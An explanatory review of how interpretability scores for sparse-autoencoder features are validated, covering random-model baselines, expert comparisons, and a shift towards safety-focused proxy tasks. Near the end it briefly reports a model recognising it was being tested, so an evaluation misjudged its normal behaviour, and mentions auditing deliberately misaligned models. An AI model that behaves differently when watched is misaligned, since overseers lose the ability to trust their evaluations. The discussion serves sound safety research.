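Van der Ben and colleagues tested only reliability. Two other studies give reasons to doubt that the scores are valid.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, to versions in which random numbers replaced what the model had learned. They trained autoencoders on both kinds of model and calculated fuzzing scores for 100 features from each autoencoder. If a high score shows that researchers have found something the model learned, features from the random versions should score much lower.

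In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but the gap between them was wider in smaller models. The procedure did give low scores, close to chance, to a control version in which each token got new random numbers every time it appeared, so that features had nothing consistent to respond to.

The features of the random models were probably easy to predict because they were simple. A random model still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the word "loan". An explainer can describe this feature correctly, and a scorer can predict when it is active. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In random models, features in later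 layers mostly still responded to one or a few tokens.

The fuzzing scores correctly showed that the descriptions predicted when the features were active, but a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has uncovered how the model works. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the scores for a random model too, so readers can see how much of the result depends on training.

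This matters for a current dispute about whether sparse autoencoders are needed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most of a network's own units without first separating them into features. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that one of Goodfire's three reasons is that automated descriptions predict when the units are active. Given Heap and colleagues' results, a comparison to random models would make that reason more convincing. Another reason, which doesn't depend on descriptions, is that removing the weakest 92% of activations in certain units made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

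Scores also depend on which texts the test uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores fell significantly when the test used only random pieces of text, rather than also including those that activated the feature most strongly. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, but a description that fits a feature's strongest activations may miss much of what the feature does the rest of the time.

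### What three experts found that the scores missed

Kim and colleagues compared scores with human judgement in November 2026. Three language models each wrote a description of each of the 16,384 Gemma features. Each description got three scores, making nine per feature: detection, fuzzing and an embedding score, which measures how similar the description is to the texts that activate the feature. Three interpretability researchers used the program DECODE to inspect some of the features and sort them into five categories, including "well-explained" and "noisy", meaning that the texts have no coherent pattern. The program then extended each researcher's labels to the remaining features.

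To judge the results, one of the paper's authors labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category. A language model had already suggested labels and reasons to this author. Kim and colleagues compared the labels using macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. For each category, it combines the share of the category's features that a method finds with the share of the method's labels for that category that are right.

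| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic rules based mainly on the scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, with labels extended by the program | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert did barely better than the automatic rules, mainly because the extended labels were poor. Labels experts gave after looking at a feature themselves reached 0.60 to 0.65.

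Most worryingly, the automatic rules classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy, while individual experts identified 67% to 87%. A researcher who relied on the scores would therefore have accepted descriptions of many features that had no coherent pattern.

This comparison probably underrates the scores. The rules counted a feature as well-explained if its average score was above 0.35, even though guessing gets 0.5 on each score. A stricter limit might have excluded more of the noisy features. DECODE also directed the experts towards ambiguous features, which are harder than average, and the reference labels are one person's judgement, not a ground truth.

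The experts also found a problem that is harder to fix with a stricter limit. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features had accurate descriptions and could have scored well, but the autoencoder had divided one pattern at an arbitrary point. The expert noticed this only by comparing the two features, and no score that tests features one at a time can detect it.

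### Predicting activity and explaining behaviour

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues argued that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A test could prove a falsifiable claim wrong. Reproducible claims hold when researchers repeat the work or change the data. Predictive claims anticipate a model's failures before anyone has seen them.

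Autointerpretability scores partly meet the first requirement, because a description's predictions can turn out to be false. But Lee and colleagues are interested in claims about what causes a model's behaviour. To test those, researchers have to change a feature's activity and see whether the model's output changes as expected. Lee and colleagues note that such changes often affect several behaviours at once or work only on some inputs.

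One of their examples shows why predicting a feature's activity is not enough. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and one of its units is active whenever it does so. In the researchers' text, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The unit could be responding to doctors, which would suggest that the model assumes doctors are male, or to men, which would be harmless. The descriptions "doctors" and "men" would both get a perfect detection score on this text. Only text about women who are doctors, or men who are not, could show which description is right.

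The same problem affects reproducibility. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found by running a model on chat conversations, but that did not carry over when they ran the same model on ordinary web text. Van der Ben and colleagues' results show a more basic failure to reproduce, since scores changed even when only the random draw of examples differed.

The third requirement is the furthest from what the scores test. A bank would like to know in advance which letters its language model will misread. It can't work this out from a description that predicts when a feature is active unless somebody also knows how the feature affects the model's output.

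### Judging a method by whether it helps

Some research teams now focus less on describing a model's parts and more on solving particular problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team had long focused mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. By December 2026, the team had shifted towards work that it expects to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One aim is to detect behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, called misaligned behaviour, when the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it. This has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

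Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends grounding the work in proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for larger safety problems.

A team with these aims can judge a tool by comparing results with and without it, much as other researchers test whether explanations help people. This comparison doesn't require a definition of interpretability or a general score, and the task often has a right answer. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. The rebuilding error could serve as a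 score, but they also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines.

This result may apply only to that task. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The two studies may not have tested the same tools, but together they suggest that success at auditing a model doesn't guarantee success at predicting its behaviour. A team that wanted one score for both tasks would still have to choose how to weight them.

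A task can also stop representing the problem it was meant to represent. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the Google DeepMind team's approach, objects that the approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice this. Its example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour in one evaluation. The model had recognised that it was being tested, so the result was a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

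Defenders of a general score can add that a task result covers a whole tool and doesn't identify which of its 16,384 descriptions are wrong. Van der Ben and colleagues regard the two kinds of evaluation as complementary, since autointerpretability scores can cover millions of features, while experiments that change features show how those features affect the model. Researchers could use the scores to choose features and then test those features on a task. They would first have to average the scores over enough draws that the same features consistently ranked highest, because otherwise the choice would depend on the draw.
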